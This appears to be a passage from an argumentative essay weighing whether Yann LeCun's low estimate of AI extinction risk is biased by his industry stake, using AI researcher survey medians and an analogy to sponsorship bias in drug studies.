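The similar medians in industry and academia do not show that LeCun's opinion was unaffected by his stake. "Industry" includes people at Anthropic, whose head warns of danger, people at Meta, which relied on open models, and engineers at companies that have no position on extinction. Their stakes could bias them in different directions, and those biases could cancel out in the median. Few of them stood to gain or lose as much as LeCun did, and survey respondents do not have to defend their answers to their employers. The people most like him may also be missing from the sample. Portfolio notes that researchers at the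 leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the newest AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

Individual opinions also vary far more than the group medians do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90 per cent of 1,321 researchers' estimates ran from 0 to 70 per cent. LeCun's near-zero estimate is at the low end of that range, and a researcher with no stake could easily hold the same view.

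The drug evidence does not show that LeCun is biased either. If 67 of 100 industry studies favour the product and 50 would have done so with other funding, then sponsorship accounts for about 17 of the 67, or a quarter. A favourable industry study picked at random would therefore probably have come out the same way without the sponsor's money. LeCun also has a long record, and what he has said and done is better evidence about him than any average.
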